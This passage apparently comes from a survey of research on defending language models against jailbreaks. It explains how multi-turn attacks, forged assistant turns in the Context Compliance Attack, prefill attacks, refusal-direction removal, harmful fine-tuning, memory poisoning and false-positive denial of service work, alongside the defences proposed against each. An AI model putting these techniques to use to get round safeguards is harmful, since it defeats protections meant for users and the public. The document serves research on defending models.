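Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, had much better results with a system that needs no additional training. A language model rates the user's current message for risk on a scale from 1 to 5. It also checks whether the conversation as a whole shows harmful intent and whether the model's replies might help someone cause harm. In simplified form, the system combines these into a score:

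F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H

R is the rating of the current message, and H is a penalty based on the earlier conversation and the previous reply. The full penalty counts if the current message looks harmless (R = 1), and half of it counts at R = 3. None of it counts at R = 5, because the message is alarming enough without it. The system adds a further penalty if the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that.

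This reduced X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench requests from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B. The system also limited Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation, to success rates of about 2% or less.

Ma and colleagues tested the system with individual parts removed. X-Teaming's success on Llama rose to 26.1% without the check of the whole conversation and to 17.1% without the check of replies, so both checks caught attacks that the rating of the current message missed. The order of the conversation seems to matter much less. Shuffling the earlier turns raised Tempest's success only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. The researchers treat this as evidence that the system uses the order, but each difference amounts to less than one request in a test of 100.

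The comparison with other defences is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues state that no existing defence specifically targeted multi-turn attacks, so they compared *THRD* with two defences designed for single turns. But Gong and colleagues tested two multi-turn defences that already existed. Neither study shows how those two would have performed compared with *THRD* under the same conditions.

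The most obvious drawback for ordinary users is the delay, about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 seconds on Llama when the checks run on a single consumer graphics card. False positives on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama. SAGE, one of the single-turn defences in the comparison, refused 99.6% of these questions on Llama. With the checks, scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 1.5 points.

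Once the system has refused a message, it refuses everything after it, so one false alarm can end a long and legitimate conversation. XSTest can't measure how often this would happen because it consists of single questions. The rule lowered X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 5.2% to 1.6%, but 5.2% still seems low enough that a general-purpose chatbot might do better without the rule.

### Why the replies matter

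A filter that reads only the user's side of a conversation has particular trouble with Crescendo. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues showed this in September 2026, in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, with a gradient-based detector called GradSafe. A gradient shows how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given text more likely. GradSafe pairs the user's request with a short word of agreement, calculates the gradient, and gives the request a high score if the gradient resembles those of known harmful requests.

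The researchers tested GradSafe on conversations and measured its accuracy as the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. On 537 multi-turn attacks written by people and 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, GradSafe reached 0.98 when it scored up to three messages at a time. This fell to 0.76 when the researchers replaced the model-written conversations with 2,000 real ones.

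A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so using it would have badly affected users. The researchers deliberately kept a few real conversations that contained jailbreak attempts, but these can hardly explain such a large increase. Even the best setting, which scored each message separately, caught only half of the attacks when the researchers allowed it to flag one in ten harmless conversations.

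More context made the detector worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where its performance fell from 0.81 when it scored single messages to 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring everything together worked best, but no setting did much better than guessing. A provider would therefore have to adjust such a detector separately for each model.

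Crescendo defeated the detector almost completely. On 149 successful automated attacks, scoring single messages did no better than guessing. Scoring three at a time gave a value of 0.31, which means the detector usually rated an ordinary conversation as more dangerous than a successful attack. The attacks evaded it without being tuned to do so, because their messages were polite and formal and the harmful material appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not process.

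Llama Guard did even worse when it received only the user's messages, although its developers designed it to read replies too. This result and the effect of removing the reply check from *THRD* strongly support using filters that read both sides of a conversation, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

### Disrupting the search

Gong and colleagues' own defence, D-Judge, is designed to mislead automated attacks about their progress. These attacks usually send the model's replies to a judge, which estimates how close the attack is to its goal. D-Judge uses a small language model to rewrite every reply before the provider sends it. The small model is trained to keep the meaning but make the text look more harmful to a judge. The attack may then stop early because its judge wrongly reports success, or build on a useless reply. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning.

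This reduced the average success rate of the five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. X-Teaming remained the most successful, at 17.0%. The researchers judged success by the model's original reply when the attack ended, so D-Judge couldn't improve its score merely by fooling the judge that measured it.

The result depends on how the attacker works. When X-Teaming continued after its judge had reported success, it succeeded in 30.8% of cases. When the attacker's judge was GPT-5.4 with a different scoring scale, D-Judge reduced the attack's success rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%. But telling the judge that replies might have been rewritten made little difference.

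A more basic limitation is that D-Judge rewrites replies without changing their meaning, so any harmful information remains. A person who reads the replies, as Russinovich and colleagues did in their manual tests, would presumably still recognise a useful answer. Gong and colleagues also concede that the defence is unlikely to work against prompts that attackers have prepared on other models. *MultiBreak* suggests this gap is serious, since its fixed scripts often succeeded without any feedback.

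Ordinary users would also receive rewritten replies. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, and its writing score fell further, from 9.65 to 8.25. MT-Bench uses a language model as its judge, so some of this loss may come from D-Judge misleading that model. Scores on a test of following precise instructions barely changed.

The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and makes an average of 1.5 attempts per reply in ordinary conversations. For a reply of 500 tokens, this would add about four seconds. Customers who run their own safety classifier on the model's replies might also get more false alarms, because D-Judge learned to produce the kind of wording that such classifiers flag.

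## The Context Compliance Attack: a conversation that never took place

Crescendo needs several genuine replies to lead a model towards an answer it would normally refuse. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, March 2025), by two of the three researchers who published Crescendo, describes a shortcut called the Context Compliance Attack. On many interfaces, the attacker can write the model's previous reply themselves. They submit a conversation that never took place, in which the assistant has already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to go into detail. The attacker's latest message accepts the offer, and the model usually continues as if it had really made that offer.

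Many-shot jailbreaking also relies on invented assistant turns, but it needs dozens or hundreds of them to establish a pattern, while the Context Compliance Attack needs only one. A filter that checks only the user's messages will probably miss the attack, as it would miss Crescendo, because the latest message is little more than a "yes".

### Why the customer's software keeps the history

On a stateless API, the customer's software supplies the conversation history, and the provider doesn't check it against what the model wrote. The homework site's programmer could change the model's first answer before sending it back with the pupil's second question.

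Russinovich gives scalability as a reason for this design in a companion blog post, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*. If each request contains everything the model needs, any of the provider's machines can answer it without first finding a stored record. The design also suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data. Its main drawback is that long conversations have to be sent in full with every request. Anthropic raised the maximum size of a request from 32 to 128 megabytes in October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

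The weakness is in the interface, so the same model can be vulnerable in one product and protected in another. The attack worked on several of OpenAI's GPT models, but Microsoft says that ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers.

It is less clear why models accept a forged turn so readily. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, suggest that safety training teaches models to scrutinise users' requests but not their own apparent earlier replies. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the research on role confusion, since neither the label nor the style of a forged turn would reveal the forgery to the model.

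### What the 2025 test found

Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Gemini models and many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their eleven tasks included getting a model to explain how to make ricin, methamphetamine or a pipe bomb, and to write ransomware, a white nationalist manifesto, a violent scene or a rant full of swear words. They tried each task up to five times on each model, counted the attack as successful on a task if it worked once, and checked the outputs by hand.

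Russinovich and Salem report that nearly all the models were vulnerable and that most tasks succeeded on the first attempt. Both versions of Llama 2 resisted all eleven tasks, but the attack succeeded on every task against both versions of the newer Llama 3.1. OpenAI's o1 did better than most, resisting five tasks, including the poison, the drug, the ransomware and the bomb.

The test was small and mostly qualitative. It used one request per category and recorded only whether any attempt succeeded, so it gives no success rates to compare with those of other attacks. Some models might have written the fight scene or the rant if asked directly, but the paper reports no such baseline. The researchers noticed that after a model complied on one subject, it often answered more freely on related ones, but they give no figures for this. The results are good evidence that the weakness was widespread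 in early 2025, but they don't show how often the attack would work on a model released in 2026.

They also don't explain why Llama 2 resisted. It can't have been immune to forged turns in general, because Anil and colleagues found that many-shot prompts worked on its 70B version. It may have refused more often.

### When a website's visitor is the forger

People without the API key can sometimes forge the conversation too. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that small businesses use to add a chatbot to their websites. Eight of them, in use on about 8,000 sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking it. Any visitor with some technical skill could therefore rewrite what the chatbot had said. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which models treat as the developer's instructions.

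In experiments, forging the history made attempts to elicit unintended behaviour three to eight times as successful. The typical goal was to make a shop's chatbot do unrelated work, such as writing code, so these figures don't measure success on dangerous requests. Strictly worded instructions from the site's developer could block this kind of misuse, but they gave limited protection against misuse of the chatbot's tools. None of the eight plugins showed the forgeries in its dashboard. Kaya and colleagues informed the plugins' developers, and the developers of the most widely used plugin fixed the problem.

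### Signing the history

One of Russinovich and Salem's two remedies is for the provider to sign the conversation. When the model finishes a reply, the provider's server calculates a short code, called a message authentication code (MAC), from the text and a secret key, and sends it with the reply. The customer's software returns both with the next request, and the server repeats the calculation before passing anything to the model. If anyone has changed a word, the codes won't match, and nobody without the key can calculate a new one. The server can then reject the request or remove the altered turn. A digital signature in the strict sense, which outsiders can also verify, is unnecessary if only the provider needs to check the text.

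Signing each reply separately would leave a gap. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix flour and water, and the model replies, "Yes, that's perfectly safe." The user could copy this reply and its valid code into another conversation, directly after a question about mixing two cleaning products. The model did write those words, but not in answer to that question. The code therefore has to cover the reply's place in the conversation as well as its text. A simple way to do this is

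t(i) = MAC(k; c, t(i−1), u(i), a(i))

Here t(i) is the code for exchange i, k is the provider's secret key, c is the conversation's identifier, u(i) is the user's message, and a(i) is the model's reply. Because each code is calculated partly from the previous one, t(i−1), a change to the first exchange invalidates every code after it. If c also identifies the account, a conversation copied to another account fails the check too. The calculation also needs to include the developer's instructions, since they can change what a reply means.

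*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar chain to prove what was said in a conversation, for example in court. Both the user and the provider sign the result, and the system can represent deleted conversations and alternative branches. In a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text, and the cryptographic operations took a few milliseconds at most.

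OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems showed what happens when the code doesn't cover a text's place. Both companies send customers the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software returns with the next request. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, describes attempts to tamper with these blocks. Both companies' servers rejected every altered block but accepted unaltered blocks in different conversations and even different accounts. In one test, a number that a model had reasoned about in one session appeared in a new session on another account.

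Most of these replays had no visible effect, and the author didn't claim to have found a serious vulnerability. Anthropic saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results. But according to an August 2026 update to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

Anthropic now ties each block of reasoning to its conversation. Its servers check that the developer's instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they differ, the server returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the reasoning and lets the model answer without it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, and to all accounts on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November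 2026. On Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, an account also can't use reasoning that an unrelated account produced.

This comes close to a signed history, but it doesn't stop the Context Compliance Attack, because the check runs only when a request contains reasoning blocks. Anthropic tells customers they can remove these blocks and keep the visible text, and an invented assistant turn never had one. The check can detect an edited conversation, but Anthropic introduced it mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Anthropic doesn't use it to establish who wrote the assistant's messages.

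Even a fully signed history would not stop every attack. A Crescendo conversation would pass every check because the model actually wrote its side. The attacker could also delete a refusal and try again, as in the manual Crescendo tests, because the codes for the earlier messages would remain valid.

### Keeping the history on the server

The other remedy is for the provider to store the conversation. The customer's software then sends only the new message and an identifier, and the provider's server retrieves the earlier turns. The customer cannot alter those turns because they never pass through the customer's software again.

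OpenAI offers this as an option. Its Conversations API stores messages, tool calls, tool outputs and other data with no fixed time limit. Customers can also continue from an individual stored response, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days by default. Anthropic introduced a more limited version on 2 November 2026. Its message threads expire five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use.

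These options don't prevent forgery as long as customers can still supply the history themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept conversations in which the customer writes the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and an attacker will choose that interface. To prevent forgery, a provider would have to make server-side history compulsory, at least for its more dangerous models.

Russinovich and Salem warn that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. A billion conversations of 21 kilobytes, the size in Xing and colleagues' test, would fill about 21 terabytes with text, which is modest for an AI provider. Finding the right record quickly from any machine is probably harder, especially when an agent has been working for hours and its history includes images and documents. Even when OpenAI stores a conversation, it bills customers for all the earlier text again with each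 new message.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A stored conversation about an illness or a legal dispute can leak, and a court can demand it. Some customers choose a stateless API to avoid these risks. But the objection is weaker for the most capable models, because Anthropic already requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 unless it has agreed to an exception. For customers without an exception, storing the conversation for an hour seems to add little privacy risk.

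### Open-weight models

Neither remedy works against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. No provider's server keeps the history, and the user can delete any check from the software around the model. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model itself so that it rejects conversations without a valid signature.

It is hard to see how this would work. The model's new replies would need valid signatures, so the signing key would have to be on the user's computer, where the user could sign forgeries with it. The user could also retrain the model to ignore signatures. A person with this much control has more direct ways to remove the safeguards.

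### The case for editable histories

Customers also have good reasons to edit conversation histories, and providers have long supported this. When Claude 3 was current, Anthropic told developers in *Request and response examples for the Messages API* that they could supply "synthetic" assistant messages.

Testing depends on developers being able to write the conversation history themselves. A developer who wants to know how a model reacts to a complaint in the tenth message can write the first nine and run the test a thousand times. Safety researchers do the same, and Microsoft included the Context Compliance Attack in PyRIT, its free testing toolkit, so that companies could test their own systems. Developers also write a few answers in the model's place to show it the format they want.

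Editable histories also let customers move a conversation to another provider. A reply from Claude has no signature that OpenAI could verify, so a strict rule would force the customer to start again. Moving a conversation can cause problems even between platforms that sell the same model. On 23 January 2026, a fault caused errors when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that each platform worked normally by itself, but that replies from an eight-hour period could still cause errors on the other platforms after the repair. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, warns its customers not to rely on editing histories with Fable 5.1.

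The third use is correction. If a model has misread a date or a user has pasted in a password, it is better to remove the mistake so that it can't influence later replies. Software for long tasks also routinely replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic's check treats many such edits as tampering when they come before a block of reasoning, even an update to the current time in the developer's instructions. The company therefore had to provide other ways to add instructions, change tools and shorten conversations.

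As a compromise, a provider could accept unsigned assistant turns but treat them as the customer's text. Safety classifiers could then apply stricter rules to conversations that contain them. Just telling the model that a turn is unverified might not help much, since Ye and colleagues found that labels had little effect on how a model internally classified a passage.

### Prefill

A prefill creates the same trust problem on a smaller scale, since the customer writes only the opening of the model's reply rather than a whole earlier turn. Those opening words can still largely determine whether the model refuses.

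Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once called prefilling a "unique ability" and recommended it for skipping introductions, producing a fixed data format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic withdrew the feature with Claude 4.6 in February 2026, and extended the withdrawal to its smallest models with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026. The older Opus 4.5 still accepts prefills, but Anthropic has deprecated that model.

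Anthropic now recommends structured outputs, which force a reply to follow a given data format, or an instruction to answer directly. Unlike a prefill, an instruction doesn't guarantee how the reply begins. The restriction on prefills covers only the last message in a request, so a customer can still write Claude's earlier replies in full.

### Stored memory

Server-side storage prevents the customer from forging the record, but harmful content can still enter the record by legitimate routes. The risk increases when an assistant has memory, which is information it keeps from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. Microsoft warned in 2026 that attackers can use memory to influence a system gradually, or to plant something that takes effect long after the user has forgotten where it came from.

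The hypothetical example in Microsoft's case study begins with a shared document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads the document and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. The case study is based on reports from three security researchers.

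A signature wouldn't help here, because the assistant wrote the memory and the provider stored it correctly. Microsoft therefore checks content for malicious instructions before saving it and compares explicit requests to save a memory with what the user seems to want. It also logs changes so investigators can trace them. Its design principles include recording where each memory came from and checking it again before use, since a memory that was harmless when saved may be outdated or misleading when retrieved.

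## Refusals that rest on the first few words of a reply

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its replies, so a prefill can decide whether the model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied it in the open-weight models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each has a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version with safety training.

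Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then gave the base versions openings like these and let them write the rest. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

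The base models had never learned to refuse harmful requests, but they had learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to open with an apology.

### Comparing the two versions token by token

To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same harmful requests along with harmful answers. They compared what the two versions predicted at every position in the answer, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

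D(k) = Σ P(w) · ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the probability the chat version gives to w as the next token, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Q(w) is the base version's probability for w in the same context. The sum is over all possible tokens, and D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that continues the harmful answer and one that doesn't. If the base version gives the harmful token a 90% probability and the chat version gives it 1%, D is about 2.2. If the chat version gives it 85% instead, D is about 0.01.

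On both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The chat version was very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but once the start was there, it predicted the rest much as the base version would. The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) · P(rest, given the opening)

Safety training had mainly reduced the first factor. That is enough in ordinary use, but it fails when an attacker gets the model past the opening of its reply. The chat version of Llama almost never gave harmful answers to the plain requests. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

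Shallow training would also explain why some attacks work even when the attacker can't write any part of the reply. One kind searches automatically for prompt text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Another samples many replies at different randomness settings until one starts without a refusal.

### Why a model that starts to comply goes on

Models tend to continue in line with earlier text. Crescendo exploits this tendency across several replies, but the tendency also exists within a single reply, so a reply that begins as a list of instructions will probably continue as one.

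Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training does little to stop refusals from depending on the first few words of a reply. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's replies begin with a refusal, few bad beginnings are left to penalise.

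*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why supervised fine-tuning concentrates on the opening of a refusal, even when the examples contain complete refusals. Each example pushes up the model's score for the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the push is proportional to 0.98. If it then gives a later word 99%, because the refusal is already under way, the push is proportional to only 0.01.

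Their measurements only partly support this. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But it levelled off around 50%, whereas their proof assumes near certainty. The researchers acknowledge the gap and treat the measurements as evidence for a weaker version of their assumption. At 50%, a later token still gives half the maximum push, so this mechanism probably isn't the whole explanation.

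Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long safe beginning. An attacker has to control the text of the reply to do this, so the attack mainly threatens open-weight models.

### Training on replies that recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to supply the missing examples. They built 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers so that it would keep its other abilities.

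The researchers applied this training to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows attack success rates as percentages. Where it gives two values, they used two sets of requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimised text added to the request | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
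| Varied randomness settings | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

The training made Llama's answers only slightly worse in ordinary use. Judges preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

The best results, against supplied openings of 5 to 40 tokens, are the least surprising because the training covered openings of up to 100 tokens. The optimised attacks, which the training didn't imitate, still succeeded nearly one time in five. The researchers warn that attackers may adapt.

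Later work has extended the effect of training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text more strongly than a standard method throughout the reply. At positions 20 to 100, the paper's measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged across three models.

But in February 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine) tested more than 20 ways of setting a reply's opening and found them consistently effective against all major open-weight models of the time. Either developers hadn't adopted deeper training, or it didn't work against such a variety of openings.

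A provider that runs the model itself could also prompt it to reassess its answer partway through a reply, by inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm remain in a model's internal activity throughout a harmful reply and show up most clearly when this marker is inserted.

### The refusal direction

At any moment, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts, such as humour or sentiment. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

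Removing this direction from a model's activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too. In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

For open-weight models, the finding means that anyone with the files and some technical skill can permanently switch off refusals, with little effect on the model's other abilities. After this change, Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench with Meta's default safety instructions and 79.9% without them, and anyone who runs the model can delete those instructions. The developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. When a company decides whether a model's weights are safe to publish, it should therefore assume that some people will use the model without refusals.

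The idea that refusal depends on a single direction now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a task is beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that they share a core. Arditi and colleagues' practical conclusion about open weights therefore still seems right.

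*Minionese* (2026) summarises other research that found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the internal representation of harmfulness remains. If this holds generally, a classifier that reads a model's activations could catch some attacks that the model's own refusals miss.

### Customers who fine-tune the model

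Several providers also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own copy of a model on examples they supply. The homework site might use it to teach the model to give hints instead of solutions. The customer never sees the model's weights, but the training can still change what the model refuses.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after just six updates on harmful examples. The first few tokens of its replies changed most, as one would expect if safety training had mainly affected them. Training on harmless data could also weaken refusals. Llama complied with 23.4% of harmful requests after learning to summarise everyday chats, though Gemma barely changed after the same training.

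The second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening tokens. It multiplies each token's contribution to the training by a weight, which can be written as

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start, r is 1 and so is the weight. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, its weight falls to 0.02, and training almost stops pushing it further. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, the weight is still 0.89, so the customer's examples can go on shaping the rest of the reply. (For the first token, β was 0.5.)

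These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Training data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of an obedient assistant | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
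| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The models still learned the harmless tasks nearly as well in most cases. The clearest loss was in mathematics on Llama, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The remedy suits a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers, but it can't protect open weights, because whoever fine-tunes them chooses the method.

Commercial fine-tuning services were still vulnerable a year later. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. After the strongest attack, the models consistently scored close to the maximum on a test of how fully and usefully they answer harmful requests. The services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models screened customers' training data, but this didn't prevent the attack.

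Some of the newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers advise companies to assume that releasing a model for fine-tuning also releases a version without safeguards. All the models they tested have since been superseded.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the last attempt failed and can try something else. An explanation of the refusal helps the attacker even more. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to update a rent payment after reading a letter from the landlord. An attacker has added a false bank account to the letter, and a guardrail that checks the agent's actions blocks the payment. If the guardrail explains that a new account must appear in at least two records, the attacker knows to forge a second record.

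In the tests, attacks succeeded in 30.3% of cases when the guardrail gave no explanation and in 39.3% when it followed hand-written rules for explaining its decisions. In most of these scenarios, the attacker was an outsider who could read and alter the agent's messages. A user who probes a chatbot can learn from its refusals in the same way.

Staying silent is also a problem, because legitimate users don't find out how to fix their requests. Man and colleagues therefore developed explanations by testing them repeatedly against an attacker that could read them. These explanations refer to what the real user asked for instead of stating a condition that an attacker could fake. With them, 31.1% of attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a silent guardrail, and agents completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks while under attack.

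Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, go further and replace refusals with decoys. When the model refuses, a second model writes a harmless text that looks like the answer the attacker wanted, so that an automated attack stops early. This resembles D-Judge, except that it does not change normal answers. The method reduced X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 77% to 13% on HarmBench requests. But GPT-4.1-mini was also the attacker, the attacker's judge and the model that wrote the decoys, and the decoys might work less well against other judges.

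The researchers found no loss of quality on an instruction-following test, but that test is unlikely to provoke many refusals, so it wouldn't reveal the main drawback for ordinary users. A nurse whose question about overdoses triggers a false positive would receive convincing nonsense instead of an honest refusal.

### Provoking refusals to deny service

Attackers can also exploit a safeguard's false positives. An attacker who can add text to other people's requests, for instance by tampering with a template in a company's software, can use the right text to make the safeguard block nearly all of them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that adding about 30 characters could block more than 97% of legitimate requests on Llama Guard 3. The text didn't look obviously harmful, so a person reading the template might not recognise it as the cause.

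The attacker in this test had a copy of the safeguard to experiment on and a way into the victim's software. Someone with that access could often do worse damage, but a stream of refusals is less conspicuous than a crash. The researchers say such an interruption could be damaging in finance and healthcare. A developer who makes a safeguard stricter to stop jailbreaks may also make this kind of sabotage easier.

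### Reasoning before the reply

If a refusal depends too much on the first words of a reply, one solution is to have the model decide before it starts the reply. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to think through the written safety policy before it answers. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI first gives a model a request and the relevant policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains on the rest without showing the policy, so the model has to learn to recall and apply it.

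*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation and a decision before its reply. With this design, the differences between the trained and untrained versions were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, whereas Qi and colleagues found such differences concentrated in the first few tokens.

The study presents this as removing a single point of attack. However, its experiments show that overwriting the decision could make a reply more or less safe, so an attacker who controls the model's output could target that decision instead. Consistent with this concern, Struppek and colleagues found that some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but were still vulnerable to openings tailored to them.

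### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one whose purpose sounded more suspicious. The model judged the user's apparent intention, although the information would be equally dangerous in both cases.

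OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is safe-completion training. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a score between 0 and 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h. The reward is their product:

reward = h · s

The numbers in this example are invented:

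| Reply to a borderline question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An answer with some risky details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A general explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, so training favours the most useful answer that the policy allows. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that decisions depend on whether a reply would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview, but it should still refuse a user who states an intention to hurt someone.

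The researchers compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this training. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it explained risks and offered alternatives.

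GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for ambiguous requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Those gains are harder to interpret because GPT-5 was also more capable and differed from o3 in many other ways.

Human reviewers reached conclusions similar to those of the language model that graded these replies. On 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, with the rest tied.

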